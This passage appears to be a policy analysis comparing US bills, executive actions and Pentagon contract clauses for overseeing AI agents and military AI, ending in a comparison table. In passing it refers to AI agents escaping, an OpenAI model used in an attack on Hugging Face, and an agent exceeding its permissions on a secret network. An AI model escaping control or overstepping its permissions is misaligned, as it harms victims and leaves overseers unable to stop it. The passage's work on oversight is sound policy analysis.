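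Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer long-term, could cover the period before release. The closest example is the outside researchers' visit to OpenAI, which came only after the attack. An evaluator working there on June 27 might have questioned the decision to let the run continue. But OpenAI chose what the visitors saw, and a permanent evaluator's access would be limited in the same way unless a contract or law guaranteed more.

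The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too, so breaking it carries no legal penalty. Trump's new federal AI office under Jay Clayton could help agencies agree on who should call a company when an agent escapes. But a president cannot create new legal powers by setting up an office, so it would have to rely on those agencies' existing powers.

States can impose their own duties on developers, as Illinois has done with an audit law. An audit might reveal careless testing at a company that also supplies the Pentagon. But state auditors could not examine the model's use on a classified network, because they have no right to access one and the Constitution prevents states from regulating federal operations.

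The ROOT CAUSE Act, proposed by House Republicans, would have CISA host an independent board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and recommend how to prevent another. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says the board would have no enforcement power and no one would face liability based on its findings. Protection from liability could encourage engineers to speak openly. At Hugging Face, such a board could have chosen its own questions instead of working within the period OpenAI had set, but a majority of its members would first have had to vote to investigate.

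### Which options reach classified systems and weapons

The Kill Switch Act does not exempt military systems, but in practice it would reach few of them. The homeland security secretary could order OpenAI to stop a model that it hosts for the Pentagon. An order to Anthropic would not affect a copy of Claude on a classified network, and the secretary could not order the Pentagon to shut that copy down because the Pentagon is not a covered company under the bill. The bill also does not require the secretary to consult the defense secretary before issuing an order, so officials could shut down a model during a military operation without first asking the Pentagon what depended on it. A duty to consult would be a sensible addition, as long as it could not delay an urgent order for days.

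The Kill Switch Act would not cover most weapons, because the software that steers a drone boat probably cost far less than $100 million to train, and its maker does not rent it out online. S. 5601 would cover a weapons maker only if the company met both of the bill's tests. The proposed Pentagon incident program looks more useful here, since it would cover systems in development, testing, and the field. It would have applied to the drone boat accidents off California, and it might apply to an agent that exceeded its permissions on a secret network, if someone detected the violation.

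The House committee's section 1513 would also close a gap in Directive 3000.09 by requiring the Pentagon to update its policies to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, even if a person makes the final choice. The Senate committee would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, including testing standards and prohibited uses, so a future secretary could not abolish the review by memorandum.

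Three bills by Democratic senators would restrict weapons more directly. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes Adam Schiff's HALO Act, which would keep a designated human commander in charge of any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons with AI, and require the Pentagon to keep records of how the system selected targets. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban lethal strikes by autonomous systems without human authorization. Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict fully autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and AI in nuclear weapons. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) defines an autonomous weapon almost exactly as Directive 3000.09 does. It also covers contracts for hosting, training and fine-tuning a model, so a supplier could not avoid it by calling its product a cloud service.

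These three bills may have better prospects in January, when Democrats take over both chambers, although Trump could veto them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would separately require the director of national intelligence to examine how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting. The AI INSIGHT Act would have CISA help civilian agencies identify the agents on their networks, limit what each one can access, and shut it off if necessary.

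### The options side by side

| Option | Who has to comply | Enforcement | Status | Classified copies | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 (reporting) | AI contractors with $100 million or more in Pentagon deals that meet the research test | Probably through contracts | In committee; place in the defense act unconfirmed | Supplier's security, but not logs it cannot see | Only makers that meet both tests |
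| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with $500 million or more in revenue from very large models | Orders, lawsuits and fines of up to $20 million a day | Introduced in July | Only if the developer hosts the model | Rarely |
| Contract clauses | Whoever signs | Loss of the contract | Some in use; many terms secret | Yes | Yes |
| Pentagon incident program | Pentagon offices; contractors' staff may report | Chain of command | In committee texts; final act unfinished | Yes | Yes |
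| June executive order | Developers that volunteer | None | Signed | Tests the model, not its later use | No |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered models | Release depends on the NSA's recommendations | In House committees | Tests the model, not its later use | Only through the underlying model |
| White House accord and embedded evaluators | Companies that agree | None in law | Voluntary | Only with clearance and access | Only with clearance and access |
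| Illinois audit law | Developers under state jurisdiction | State authorities | State law | No | No |

Most of the delay in the 2026 incidents came in noticing a problem or telling the victims, rather than in stopping the agents. Reports can't stop an agent, as critics of the reporting bill can fairly point out, but they address this delay if someone reads them. The Pentagon's responsible AI office was badly understaffed in February, so Congress would need to require the reports and also fund staff to read them.

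The main fear about the Kill Switch Act is that an official would use it against a company the administration dislikes. The bill at least requires an incident and a report to Congress, and it allows challenges in the D.C. Circuit. None of these protections applied to the June export order. They would be more convincing if an order expired after a fixed period unless the secretary justified a renewal.

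Contract clauses are the quickest way to control a copy of a contractor's AI system on the Pentagon's own servers. Officials can waive them, but Congress could make the most important ones compulsory. It could also require the Pentagon to report every waiver, which would make it harder to grant concessions quietly.

The Pentagon's incident program has a different weakness, because it would rely on officials to report failures of systems they had chosen and may want to keep. Letting contractors' staff report failures should help, as would giving Congress's auditors regular access to the repository.

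A compulsory review before release could delay a useful model by up to 60 days while foreign developers keep working. The delay could not run longer, because a government that missed the deadline would lose the right to hold up the release. A stronger objection is that the review would miss models a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model in the Hugging Face attack.

Evaluators can start voluntary checks without waiting for Congress, but companies can limit or end these checks, and a company is most likely to do that when it has something to hide. The Pentagon could make evaluators' access harder to withdraw by requiring it in the next contract for a frontier model.
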